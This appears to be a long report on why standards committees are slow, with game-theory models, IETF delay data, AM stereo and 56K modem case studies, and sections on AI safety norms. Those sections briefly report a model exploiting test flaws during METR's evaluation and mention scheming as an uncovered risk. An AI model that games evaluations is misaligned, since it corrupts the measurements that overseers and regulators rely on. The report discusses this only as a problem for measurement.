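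Companies with poor proposals may all concede at the deadline. Damiano and colleagues call the wait beforehand "stalling", and a later deadline only makes it worse. Or these companies may refuse to concede even at the deadline, because each still thinks its rival's proposal is probably just as poor. A later deadline helps with this kind of deadlock, since it gives the companies more time to learn from each other's refusal to concede.

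The best deadline is the shortest one that gets every low-quality company to concede. If each low-quality company initially thinks its rival's proposal is probably good, it concedes immediately and the committee needs no time. If each is nearly certain that the rival's proposal is also poor, persuading it would take too long and an immediate coin toss is better. Waiting is worthwhile only between these extremes, and only for a limited time.

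A committee may be unable to convince its members that it will impose one long delay. Damiano, Li and Suen find in *Optimal delay in committees* (2021) that several shorter delays can still help. The best arrangement alternates between periods when members concede as much as possible and periods when they concede nothing.

### When patience wins instead of quality

The company most willing to wait wins a war of attrition. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a company is more willing to wait only because its proposal is better, but in practice there are other reasons. A company that sells well without a common standard loses little from another year of argument, even if its proposal is poor. Small companies often want a standard more than large ones do, according to work by the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro that Farrell and Simcoe cite, so delay may favour large companies' proposals.

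Delay may also do nothing to improve the choice. The model assumes that a company can't infer the quality of its rival's proposal from the quality of its own. If the two proposals are always equally good, the companies are back in the contest with nothing to discover, and all the waiting is wasted. Anyone defending a long argument as careful evaluation would therefore want evidence that the side with the better proposal tends to outlast the other. If it doesn't, an early random choice does just as well on quality and saves time.

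### Reducing what the winner gains

A committee can also shorten the argument by reducing vested interest, since the wait is proportional to vested interest here too. Many standards bodies do something like this by requiring members to disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This requirement lowers the winner's share and probably raises the loser's.

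Farrell and Simcoe find that companies need not put less work into their proposals when winning brings them less. A company benefits from an improvement only if its proposal wins, and a long argument delays that benefit. In the example, suppose the winner's and loser's shares always add up to 3. Cutting vested interest from 2 to 1 halves the average argument, from 4.5 years to 2.3, and slightly raises what a company expects to gain from a small improvement, from 0.825 to 0.833 per unit of quality. A further cut to 0.5 halves the argument again and lowers the expected gain to 0.814, a loss of about 2 percent.

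A tie-breaker has a similar effect. With shares of 2 and 1, the same expected gain is 0.83 if the companies argue to the end, 0.93 if the tie-breaker stops them at 14 months, and 1.00 with an immediate coin toss. Companies can also put too much work into their proposals, because improving one that is going to lose anyway only makes its sponsor hold out longer, which leaves the committee worse off.

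### Other ways to avoid deadlock

Meeting more often does little to speed up a committee if its members are bargaining rather than working out technical problems. In 1994 the IEC reported that it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 percent, while the preparatory and technical stages took about as long as before. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell 1996), an earlier version of this research, discusses other remedies: changes to patent policy and voting rules, early starts and optional features.

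A committee that starts early can agree before companies have built products around rival designs, but it knows less about what people will need. For example, the designers of version 4 of the Internet Protocol gave each address 32 bits, which turned out to be too few. Companies also contribute little before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards rely heavily on universities and government laboratories.

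A supermajority rule, like the one at ISO and IEC, stops a lone objector from blocking a decision, but a large enough minority can still hold out. In *Conclave*, Kwiek models a committee that votes repeatedly until one side has enough votes, where each extra round leaves the members worse off. Kwiek finds that a supermajority rule moves power from the median voter to more extreme ones. But Chan and colleagues find that simple majority rule gives impatient members more influence, while rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

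Members may also agree on part of a standard and leave the disputed part open. The committee for the V.42 modem standard ended an impasse by including both competing protocols. Products that use different options may not work together, but a shared framework makes converters easier to build. Users may have to pay for the converters, so companies have a reason to leave too much open.

A standards body can put the competing camps in separate groups. This works if their technologies turn out to serve different purposes, as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi did. If everyone still needs a single standard, the groups may only become more committed to their own designs. An IEEE committee on ultra-wideband wireless networking disbanded after three years because two factions, each with its own consortium, could not compromise. Separate groups also make it easier for a company to choose whichever standards body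 is most likely to approve its product, a practice called forum shopping.

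## What changes when the norm concerns AI safety

Compatibility standards are largely self-enforcing. In the 3-2-0 example, a company whose rival has committed gets 2 by following and 0 by going its own way, so nobody has to make it follow. Many safety norms are different, because a company may do best when its rival takes on the burden of a safeguard and it doesn't.

### When nobody follows the leader

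Suppose two AI companies are deciding whether to adopt a costly safeguard, such as an extra month of testing before each release. The table gives one company's payoff for each combination of choices. The game and its figures were invented for this report as an illustration.

| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Company adopts** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company skips** | 4 | 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each company gets 1 more by skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both adopted it.

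If one company adopts the safeguard first, its rival gets 4 by carrying on as before and only 3 by following. A committee agreement doesn't solve the problem either, since each company would still gain 1 by quietly breaking it. Farrell and Saloner's case for letting committee members act alone is also weaker here, because it depends on the others following whoever moves first.

Adopting the safeguard becomes the better choice only if skipping it costs a company more than 1, whether through lost sales, a higher insurance premium or a fine. If a regulator catches only half of the companies that skip it, the fine has to exceed 2.

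Lowering the payoff for skipping a safeguard can be enough to sustain a norm but not to start one. Suppose a lone adopter gets −1 instead of 0, perhaps because customers leave for the faster rival, and skipping lowers a company's payoff by 1.5. Each company then does best by matching its rival. It gets −0.5 instead of −1 by skipping when its rival skips, and 3 instead of 2.5 by adopting when its rival adopts. In this case, a leader that publicly commits to the safeguard can expect its rival to follow.

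Companies that face the same choice repeatedly may also restrain each other. Suppose each adopts the safeguard until the other skips it, and then skips it forever. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing by cheating if it values a payoff in the next round at least a third as much as the same payoff now. This condition is easy to meet in an ordinary industry, but harder if companies can't see what safeguards their rivals use or believe that a short lead will decide the contest.

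### Which AI norms are closer to coordination

A common format for incident reports is close to a compatibility standard. Companies and regulators save effort if everyone uses the same one, and nobody gains much by using a different one. There is some demand for this kind of norm. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe firms that are unsure which of the many AI principles, frameworks and standards to follow. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a shared machine-readable format for describing an AI system's risks, so that a company doesn't have to document the same system differently in each country.

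Even a format may need pressure from buyers to spread, since someone has to pay to fill it in. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. It spread through a US executive order and government purchasing requirements, without a treaty.

Agreeing on the format of an incident report is also easier than agreeing to file one. A company that reports an embarrassing failure may lose customers to a rival that stays silent, so the duty to report is closer to the safeguard game. By contrast, protecting a model's weights from theft is partly in a company's own interest, so the company will do some of it whatever its rivals do. It may still spend less on security than the public would like, because a thief could use the model to harm people outside the company.

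The pressure to race is clearest when a safety norm would delay a release. After its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the second-longest lead up to July 2026 lasted a little over three months. A company that held back a leading model for three months could therefore lose most or all of its lead. This gives some idea of what a delay might cost, though leading an index is not the same as making money.

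Some companies have promised to delay anyway. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes company frameworks that commit a developer to stop scaling or deploying its models if they reach a set level of capability and the protections appear insufficient. At the time, other developers had not committed to any precautions. Such a promise requires little of a company until a model reaches the threshold, so making one is weak evidence that the company will keep it when a rival is close behind.

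### Companies that earn more without a norm

In the basic war of attrition, companies gain nothing until the committee agrees. With a safety norm, they may profit from the delay, for instance by releasing models without waiting for tests. The following extension of the model is original to this report.

Suppose each company earns *u* a year for as long as there is no norm. Holding out for a short time *dt* still postpones the loser's payoff *b*, at a cost of *rb* × *dt*, but the company now earns *u* × *dt* in the meantime. The net cost of waiting equals the expected gain when

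λ(*a* − *b*) = *rb* − *u*, or λ = (*rb* − *u*) / (*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *r* = 0.105 as before, and *u* = 0.1, each company concedes at a rate of about 0.11 a year instead of 0.21. The average argument lasts 4.5 years instead of 2.4, and one in three lasts more than five years, up from about one in eight. Each company still expects a total payoff of 2, including what it earns while it waits, so the longer argument leaves the companies no worse off.

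If *u* is above about 0.21, neither company concedes, because earning 0.21 a year forever is worth 2 at this discount rate, as much as a company gets by accepting its rival's proposal. Between about 0.21 and 0.32, each company would still like its own proposal to win. Both could keep attending meetings and sponsoring drafts in a committee that will never agree, and an outsider might mistake this for progress. Above that range, neither company wants any norm.

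Outside pressure works in the opposite direction. If buyers hold off or insurers charge more until there is a norm, *u* may be negative. At *u* = −0.1, the average argument lasts only 1.6 years. So a buyer may speed up a committee without taking a side in its argument.

As in the basic model, greater impatience speeds up agreement only if the negotiators themselves lose from delay. If waiting destroys 20 percent of value a year instead of 10, and *u* stays at 0.1, the average length of the argument falls from 4.5 years to 1.4. Rapid progress in AI could prolong the argument, because it may make each year without a norm more profitable.

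### How fast the technology moves

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert hours, that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR 2026).

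The default voting and comment periods at ISO and IEC add up to 38 weeks. In that time, the horizon would grow about fourfold at the pace since 2023, and eightfold at the pace since 2024.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training had improved by 6 points a year. But Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no newer model in Epoch's data had beaten it by 1 September, when the trend pointed to about 165.

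The speed-up may not extend to every subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds an acceleration on three of four measures, but these mainly cover programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. A norm about biological weapons might go out of date at a different rate from one about hacking.

OpenAI's results show how much the rate of improvement can vary between capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5 percent for the older model. On LifeSciBench, a life sciences test, the score rose only from 59.9 to 60.3 percent.

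### How long a test stays useful

Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR's January update more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. By March, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices as models reached the limits of the test suite. On 8 May, little more than three months after the January update, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

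The next problem was cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of its figures for the model robust. A norm requiring extra safeguards above, say, 40 hours would have applied to the model only if METR counted these attempts as successes.

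FrontierMath has a longer record. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, can take a research mathematician days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the original set of 48 private problems to 1 July 2025. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that the best model that month solved three of them, or 6.3 percent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, a score of 38 percent. In September, 14 months after almost every model had failed the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and the test could no longer separate the best models.

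The first and last scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 percent of the whole benchmark. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. These changes are far too small to explain the rise, but a norm based on the original test would have relied on faulty questions for almost a year.

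### How often a revised norm is up to date

FrontierMath is not a safety test, but 14 months is a reasonable figure for a rough calculation, again this reference's own. Suppose a committee takes *T* months to write a norm, and the content goes stale *S* months after drafting starts. The committee begins the next edition as soon as it publishes the last one. Each edition is then current for *S* − *T* months, and a new one appears every *T* months, so the share of time with a current norm is

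(*S* − *T*) / *T*,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The last column of the table supposes a norm that lasts for five years.

| Time to write each edition | Current if content lasts 14 months | Current if content lasts 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0% | 67% |
| 25 months | 0% | 100% |
| 10 months | 40% | 100% |
| 7 months | 100% | 100% |

To keep a norm current all the time, a committee has to finish each edition within half the time that the content lasts. The 38 weeks at ISO and IEC come to about 8.7 months, so even if drafting took no time, a norm with a 14-month life would be current only 60 percent of the time. In the basic war of attrition model, the average argument lasts 2.4 years, about twice as long as the content would last.

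The formula underrates committees in one respect, because it assumes that they fix the content on the first day. If a committee could update its draft until the enquiry stage begins, 24 weeks before publication under the default periods, then a committee that takes 25 months would have a current norm about a third of the time. But each late change gives members something new to argue about.

A committee could also start new editions before finishing old ones. If each edition takes 10 months and the committee starts another every four months, it always has a current norm, although it needs up to three drafting groups at once. But overlapping editions don't help if the content is fixed at the start and drafting takes longer than 14 months, because every edition is already stale when it is published.

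### Process norms last longer

A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days doesn't depend on what the latest model can do, so it may remain useful for many years. Wasi and colleagues similarly distinguish the information security standard ISO 27001 from a standard for how a deployed AI model behaves. ISO 27001 sets out how an organisation manages security, and its aims are fairly stable. A standard for model behaviour has to deal with a product that changes quickly and may respond unpredictably to new inputs.

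Process norms still contain details that become outdated. A reporting duty needs a definition of an incident, and a law that applies above a certain amount of computing power may miss a capable model that needed less. Company frameworks have the same weakness. OpenAI published its first one in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. In January 2025, Pistillo observed that OpenAI's later models had shown dangerous capabilities that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal. Lawmakers and committees can reduce this problem by putting the details in an annex that a smaller group can update.

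### A stale norm may still be better than none

A stale norm often still has value, though the table counts it as worthless. An old security requirement still stops old attacks, and an old test can remain informative about companies that are behind the leaders. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek's models first passed GPT-5's score of 150 at the end of July 2026, almost a year after GPT-5 came out. A test that GPT-5 had outgrown could still have been useful for DeepSeek's models for most of that year.

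If an outdated norm provides half the benefit of a current one, a committee that takes 25 months per edition achieves half of the possible benefit once its first edition is out, and one that takes 10 months achieves 70 percent. A slow committee is well worth having when outdated norms keep this much of their value.

The harm an outdated norm does depends partly on what happens when a model reaches the top of the scale. If a rule requires extra safeguards above a certain score, an outdated test may impose them on models that don't need them, which is costly but cautious. An outdated test is more dangerous when the rule treats a model as safe once it passes a fixed set of attacks, because the test lets through models that are vulnerable to newer ones. If a court or an insurer accepts the pass as proof of reasonable care, the developer has less reason to look for newer attacks, and the public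 could be better off with no norm at all.

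## Internet protocols, 1993 to 2003: measuring committee delay

The models above calculate waiting times from invented payoffs. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) measured real delays at the IETF, the internet standards body, and linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to the commercialisation of the internet.

The IETF is a good place to study delay because its drafts and mailing lists are public and its membership changed quickly. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that 21 people attended the first meeting in 1986 and that meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 by 2001. Most of the early members were academic and government researchers. People from commercial organisations made up about half of participants in 1993 and more than 80 percent in 2001.

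### Rough consensus

Anyone can join an IETF discussion or submit a draft. The work takes place in working groups, each focused on a particular problem. A steering group of experienced members must approve every new working group, partly to prevent forum shopping. Members discuss drafts on a public mailing list and at three meetings a year. A draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it.

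To publish a draft, a working group needs "rough consensus". The IETF has no formal definition of this, but members usually describe it as the group's dominant view, supported by well over 51 percent of active participants. The group's chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus and then makes a last call for comments. The steering group reviews the draft, asks the whole IETF for comments, and may send objections back to the working group.

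Members sometimes dispute the chair's judgement. A July 2026 report from the IETF's leaders lists a complaint against the chairs of its working group on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The complaint was that they had falsely claimed consensus to publish a draft.

The same process produces both standards and non-binding documents. A new standard, called a "proposed standard", specifies exactly what products must do to work with others. A non-binding document may describe an experiment or give advice, but it has no official endorsement and contains nothing to comply with. For example, the IETF published a method for managing network congestion as an experimental document so that engineers could try it, and members later resubmitted the ideas as a standard.

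### When delay is useful

Farrell and Simcoe model committee delay as a war of attrition in which each proposal's quality is fixed and hidden from rivals. In Simcoe's later model, everyone can see how good the proposals are, and they improve while the members argue, so some delay is useful.

In each round, the members pay the cost of taking part and try to improve their designs. The member with the best design then asks the others to accept it, and may offer them a concession, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. If anyone refuses, another round begins. The members agree once the best design reaches a certain quality.

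If nobody cares whose design wins, the members stop at the point that is best for the group. They also do so if a concession gives the loser as much as it takes from the winner, as a cash payment would. Delay is excessive only when members have conflicting stakes and concessions take more from the winner than they give the loser.

Here is a simplified example with invented figures. Two companies each make a proposal immediately and a new one every year until they agree. Each proposal's quality, *q*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each year of delay reduces a payoff's value by 10 percent. When the companies adopt the better proposal, its sponsor gets *q* + *d* and the other company gets *q* − *d*, so *d* measures how much their interests conflict. There are no concessions.

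Let *V* be what each company expects before it sees the year's proposals. Waiting another year is worth 0.9*V*, so the loser accepts only if

*q* − *d* ≥ 0.9*V*.

The two companies together would be better off accepting any proposal with *q* above 0.9*V*. The loser holds out for something better because it may win next year.

| Conflict (*d*) | Lowest quality accepted | Average wait | Average quality | Each company expects |
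|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.0 years | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.7 years | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 2.8 years | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Conflict improves the standard, but not by enough to make up for the delay. In practice it may not improve the standard at all because, as Simcoe points out, members may have to make a design clumsier to satisfy everyone.

### A comparison group inside the committee

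A standard might take a long time because members disagree about who should win, because the technology is complex, or because the chair is slow. To separate these causes, Simcoe used the non-binding documents, which go through the same process as standards, often in the same working group, but give members much less to fight over.

The full manuscript, Simcoe (2010), follows 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups. Of these, 1,053 became proposed standards, 553 became non-binding documents and 933 expired. The IETF took an average of 774 days, from first draft to last revision, to agree on a proposed standard and 595 days to agree on a non-binding document.

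The 179-day difference alone doesn't measure conflict, since standards may also be harder to write. Simcoe therefore tested whether the difference grew as working groups became more commercial, as measured by a "suit-to-beard ratio". This is the percentage of organisations on a group's mailing list with commercial email addresses (mostly ending in .com or .net) in the year before a draft first appeared. A higher percentage suggests that the technology is closer to the market, where a standard is more likely to affect somebody's product.

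Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the difference. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so Simcoe estimates that commercialisation added about eight months to the time a typical standard took.

Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about three to six months longer, again relative to non-binding documents. Simcoe suggests these authors are less able or less willing to make concessions. A large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, but a university researcher may be working on only one. This result is less certain than the first. When Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, the combined effect fell to 92 days and was no longer statistically significant, though the effect for academic authors alone was 185 days and remained significant.

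### How well the result holds up

The comparison could mislead if authors moved controversial proposals from one track to the other. For example, a company facing fierce opposition might settle for a non-binding document, which would remove some of the worst conflicts from the standards and make the effect look too small. Simcoe checked for this and other kinds of selection in several ways. The last column of the table multiplies each estimate by the 30-point rise in participation.

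| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Delay from a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 7.7 months |
| Only standards and non-binding documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 6.7 months |
| Similar documents, compared within the same working group | 5.4 | 5.3 months |
| Using words in the first draft to predict its intended track | 12.3 | 12.1 months |
| Standards alone, with no comparison group | 4.2 | 4.1 months |

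The fourth method relies on the IETF convention of writing words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" in capitals to mark what a product has to do. If a first draft contains many of these words, its authors probably intended it to become a standard, whatever happened to it later. Simcoe also ran the analysis with expired drafts included, and the effect of private-sector participation remained.

All five estimates are positive and statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is less certain. The main estimate is larger than the one for standards alone, partly because non-binding documents became slightly faster as private-sector participation rose, after Simcoe's adjustments for year and technology. The eight-month figure therefore describes standards relative to non-binding documents.

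Conflict also explains only part of the slowdown. Without those adjustments, the time to agree grew by 49 days a year for standards and 31 days a year for non-binding documents. If members had little reason to fight over non-binding documents, as Simcoe assumes, then something else was slowing down both.

We can't tell from the study whether the IETF should have left these choices to the market. Simcoe had no comparable set of protocols that companies settled by competition, and he did not estimate how much the delays harmed users or measure the standards' quality directly. Standards that took longer received more citations, perhaps because the extra time improved them, or perhaps because members spend longer on important standards, which people cite more anyway.

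### How long standards bodies take now

The IETF has become slower since the period Simcoe studied. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, find that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. These figures cover standards and non-binding documents together. The documents did not get longer. They became more complex in some respects, but no measure of complexity correlated strongly with the delay. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that authors now discuss their drafts with more people, which takes time and leads to more revisions.

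Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, looked more closely at samples of 20 documents from each year studied. The median time to publication was 365 days in 1998, 1,081 in 2008 and 1,221 in 2018. In the 2018 sample, about 80 percent of the time passed before the draft left the working group, so faster editing and final review could save only a little time.

Some of this time was well spent. Version 1.3 of TLS took 1,576 days, 1,400 of them in the working group. Members built and tested several implementations, researchers formally checked the design, and trials on real networks revealed problems when the standard was almost ready. This kind of delay counts as useful in Simcoe's model, and a safety test for AI might need similar trials.

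Members are nonetheless unhappy with the pace. In the latest IETF community survey (2026), respondents rated the timeliness of IETF documents "Poor" for the fifth year running. No other attribute was rated so low, and respondents still thought working groups consistently decided by rough consensus.

The IEC's average of 87 months dates from 1991. Dividing the number of projects under way by the number a body publishes in a year gives a rough estimate of the current average. IEC (2026) reports 1,832 active projects and 824 publications for 2025, which implies about 2.2 years, or 27 months. ISO (2024) reports 4,104 projects and 1,465 publications for 2023, which implies about 2.8 years.

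These estimates assume that projects arrive at a steady rate and that committees finish nearly all of them. ISO registered 1,879 new projects in 2023, more than it published, and dividing by that number instead gives 2.2 years. Both bodies also publish amendments and other short documents, which may take less time than a full standard. Still, the IEC has probably become much faster since 1991.

Deadlines may be one reason. ISO and IEC can cancel a project that takes too long, while authors at the IETF can keep a draft alive by revising it. Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, found one draft that had circulated for more than 22 years. Formal bodies can also move quickly if their members agree. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, says that an ISO standard can take as little as nine months.

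### Starting early and publishing without endorsement

Simcoe's results support the case for starting a committee early, before its members have much money at stake. For drafts first submitted in 1993 and 1994, Simcoe found no sign that private-sector participation delayed standards. By the early 2000s, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added about 12 days. The effect was strongest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies were developing new products. Engineers had settled many of the more basic protocols, such as the one that gives each device an address, before most of the companies arrived.

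This evidence is indirect, since nobody assigned similar problems to early and late committees. But it fits the model and suggests that people who want a norm for a new AI risk should start before each company has built its own test. It may be too late to avoid a conflict over risks that the companies already test for.

Simcoe used companies' share of participants as a sign that a standard had become commercially important. Excluding companies would not make the standard less important, and the committee would lose people who know the technology and will have to apply the norm. Academic authors, who might seem the obvious replacements, were associated with longer delays.

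A committee can also publish a non-binding document first and decide later whether to endorse it. For example, publishing a dangerous-capability test as experimental would let developers and outside evaluators find its faults before anyone had to pass it. This saves a useful but limited amount of time. Even non-binding documents took the IETF 595 days (almost 20 months) in Simcoe's sample, longer than the 14 months that FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted.

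Committees can publish these documents quickly partly because the documents have little commercial effect. If a regulator or a large customer began to require an experimental AI test, companies would have the same reasons to fight over it as over a formal standard. A committee that wants to publish early may therefore need to persuade regulators and customers to wait before relying on the result.

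## AM stereo, 56K modems and mobile phones: leaving the choice to the market

Simcoe measured how long committees take, but had no similar standards settled in the market to compare them with. Three well-known episodes give some idea of what can happen when the choice is left to the market. American radio stations went more than eleven years without an official standard for AM stereo after the regulator left the choice to them and the manufacturers. Sellers of 56K modems began competing with rival designs in 1997, but agreed on a common one in a committee within a year. In mobile phones, Europe adopted a single standard while American networks used several.

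### A regulator declines to choose

AM stereo sends two-channel sound over the AM radio band. Stations wanted it because they were losing listeners to FM, which had offered stereo since 1961. *FCC Policy and AM Stereo* (Huff, 1988) reports that AM had 70 percent of American radio listeners in 1973 and FM had 70 percent by 1985.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry into AM stereo in 1977. Five companies offered systems, and a radio built for one could not play another's broadcasts in stereo. In April 1980 the commissioners voted 4–2 for Magnavox's system. They withdrew the choice in July, after the FCC's technical office reported that it was "not wholly defensible". Staff had scored the systems on several technical measures, and the ranking changed each time they revised the scores.

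| System | Scores behind the April 1980 choice | Revised scores, July 1980 | Scores in March 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnavox | 73 | 51 | 76 |
| Belar | 71 | 41 | 58 |
| Motorola | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Harris | 63 | 50 | 72 |
| Kahn | 59 | 51 | 65 |

In March 1982 the FCC gave up trying to choose an AM stereo standard. It explained that the test data did not come from a uniform procedure, that the weight given to each measure depended on the analyst, and that the scores were too close to settle the choice. A committee comparing tests for dangerous AI capabilities could have the same problem, since someone has to decide how to weigh realism against cost or speed.

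The FCC had also asked about two other solutions. One was a radio that could decode all five systems, which Farrell and Simcoe would call a converter. Kahn said it would add only 4 to 6 percent to the cost of a receiver, but Sony, Matsushita and others thought it too expensive and doubted that a radio could switch among the systems automatically. The other was a lottery to pick one system. Most commenters opposed it because they believed there was enough technical information to choose properly. Companies may dislike a lottery even when the experts can't agree on a ranking.

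Stations could therefore use any system that met basic technical limits. The FCC expected competition to improve the systems and lower their cost, and it did not want to give one manufacturer a monopoly. The ABC and NBC networks, tired of the delays, supported the decision. General Electric objected that listeners would have little influence over the choice, because nobody can receive stereo until a station transmits it. James Quello, a commissioner who went along with the decision, warned that broadcasters would have to guess which system the public would accept.

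### How waiting fed on itself

A station gained little from stereo until its listeners had suitable radios. Manufacturers did not want to build radios for a system that stations might abandon, and listeners had no reason to pay for stereo while few stations offered it. In its chronology *AM Stereo Broadcasting*, the FCC blames the delay on broadcasters and manufacturers who were unwilling to invest in a system that might lose out.

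A station can have a strong reason to wait before buying stereo equipment. Suppose, with invented figures, that the equipment costs 40 and is worth 100 if its system becomes the standard but nothing otherwise. If the chance of picking the right system is *p*, the expected gain from buying now is 100*p* − 40. With five equally likely winners, *p* is 0.2 and the station expects to lose 20.

The station may not buy even when there is a clear favourite. If it expects to know the winner in a year, it can wait and then make a certain profit of 60, which is worth 54 today if a year's delay costs 10 percent. Buying now is better only if *p* is above 0.94. But the winner becomes clear only if enough stations buy, so if they all wait, they learn nothing from the delay. A station that expected to wait eleven years would buy once *p* rose above 0.59, which still requires a strong favourite.

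The pre-emption game leaves this problem out. In that model the market is quick because the contest ends as soon as a company commits. The sponsors of AM stereo committed early, but their customers caused the delay. Buyers have hesitated in other contests too. Farrell and Simcoe cite Dranove and Gandal's finding that announcing DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD.

The sponsors also fought outside the market. Kahn and Motorola spent years in lawsuits. According to Besen and Saloner, some of Harris's competitors got the FCC to revoke its approval of Harris's equipment, so stations using it had to stop broadcasting in stereo for a time. Harris later dropped out, and stations switched to Motorola's system, C-Quam.

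In October 1992 a new federal law gave the FCC a year to adopt a single AM stereo standard. The FCC counted 591 stations using C-Quam, 37 using Harris's system and fewer than 20 using Kahn's, so at least 91 percent of AM stereo stations used C-Quam. Manufacturers had sold 24 million C-Quam receivers, and none built radios for Kahn's system. The FCC made C-Quam the official standard in November 1993.

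Most of the stations that bought stereo equipment had thus chosen the same system before the regulator did. But the country already had nearly 4,000 AM stations in 1961, and fewer than 650 were broadcasting in stereo three decades later.

### Did the market pick the best system?

Motorola's system, C-Quam, had come third, first and third in the FCC's three sets of scores, so the market's choice was at least respectable. Critics thought Kahn's system was better. The FCC's *Supplemental Order* (1994) answered 20 comments that the agency had overlooked, all opposing C-Quam. Some complained of technical flaws, and others said that Motorola had manipulated the market or that drivers had no choice because car radios came only with C-Quam. The FCC replied that each system had advantages and disadvantages, and that car and radio makers had chosen C-Quam in anticipation of what customers wanted. It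 relied mainly on the market's convergence over 12 years. But convergence is weak evidence of quality when each buyer wants whatever the others are likely to buy.

It is also unclear how much the lack of a standard held AM stereo back. Many AM stations had turned to news and talk, which gain little from stereo. The FCC said in 1982 that if no system caught on, listeners evidently did not want one. Low sales would not show this, because fear of choosing the wrong system would discourage buyers even if they wanted stereo. Still, the FCC had reached its Magnavox decision in about three years, roughly as long as it had taken to decide on FM stereo. If it had stuck to that decision, stations would have had a standard thirteen years earlier, though perhaps not the best one.

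### 56K modems: why internet providers did not coordinate

The effect of a missing standard is easier to see with 56K modems, which could download data over a telephone line at up to 56,000 bits per second instead of 33,600. Two groups of companies launched them in early 1997, one led by US Robotics (which 3Com took over that year) with a design called x2, and the other led by Rockwell with a design called K56flex. The two designs performed equally well, but a customer whose internet provider used the other design got only the old speed.

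*Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) studied the choices of more than 2,200 internet providers in 2,300 local calling areas. Customers nearly always connected to a provider within their local calling plan, so each area worked as a small market. This makes the study unusual, because most standards contests happen only once and leave nothing to compare.

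Augereau and colleagues first checked how evenly providers split between the designs. If four providers in a town each tossed a coin, they would split two against two 37.5 percent of the time and all choose the same design 12.5 percent of the time. Providers trying to coordinate would all choose the same design more often. In the data, providers split evenly more often than they would have if each had chosen independently at random.

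Providers' choices could also reflect their size or their customers, so the economists built a statistical model that included these factors and the expected choices of local competitors. Rivals influence each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. To deal with this, the economists relied on the fact that providers' territories only partly overlap. Two competitors in one town may serve different customers elsewhere, and those differences help predict which design each will choose. The economists again found that the more of a provider's local competitors adopted a design, the less likely the provider was to adopt it.

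Suppose 120 people in a town own x2 modems, another 120 own K56flex modems, and three providers already support x2. A fourth provider can expect about 30 customers if it also picks x2, but it could have all 120 K56flex owners if it picks K56flex. Picking K56flex makes sense for the provider, but it keeps the town divided and gives new buyers another reason to wait.

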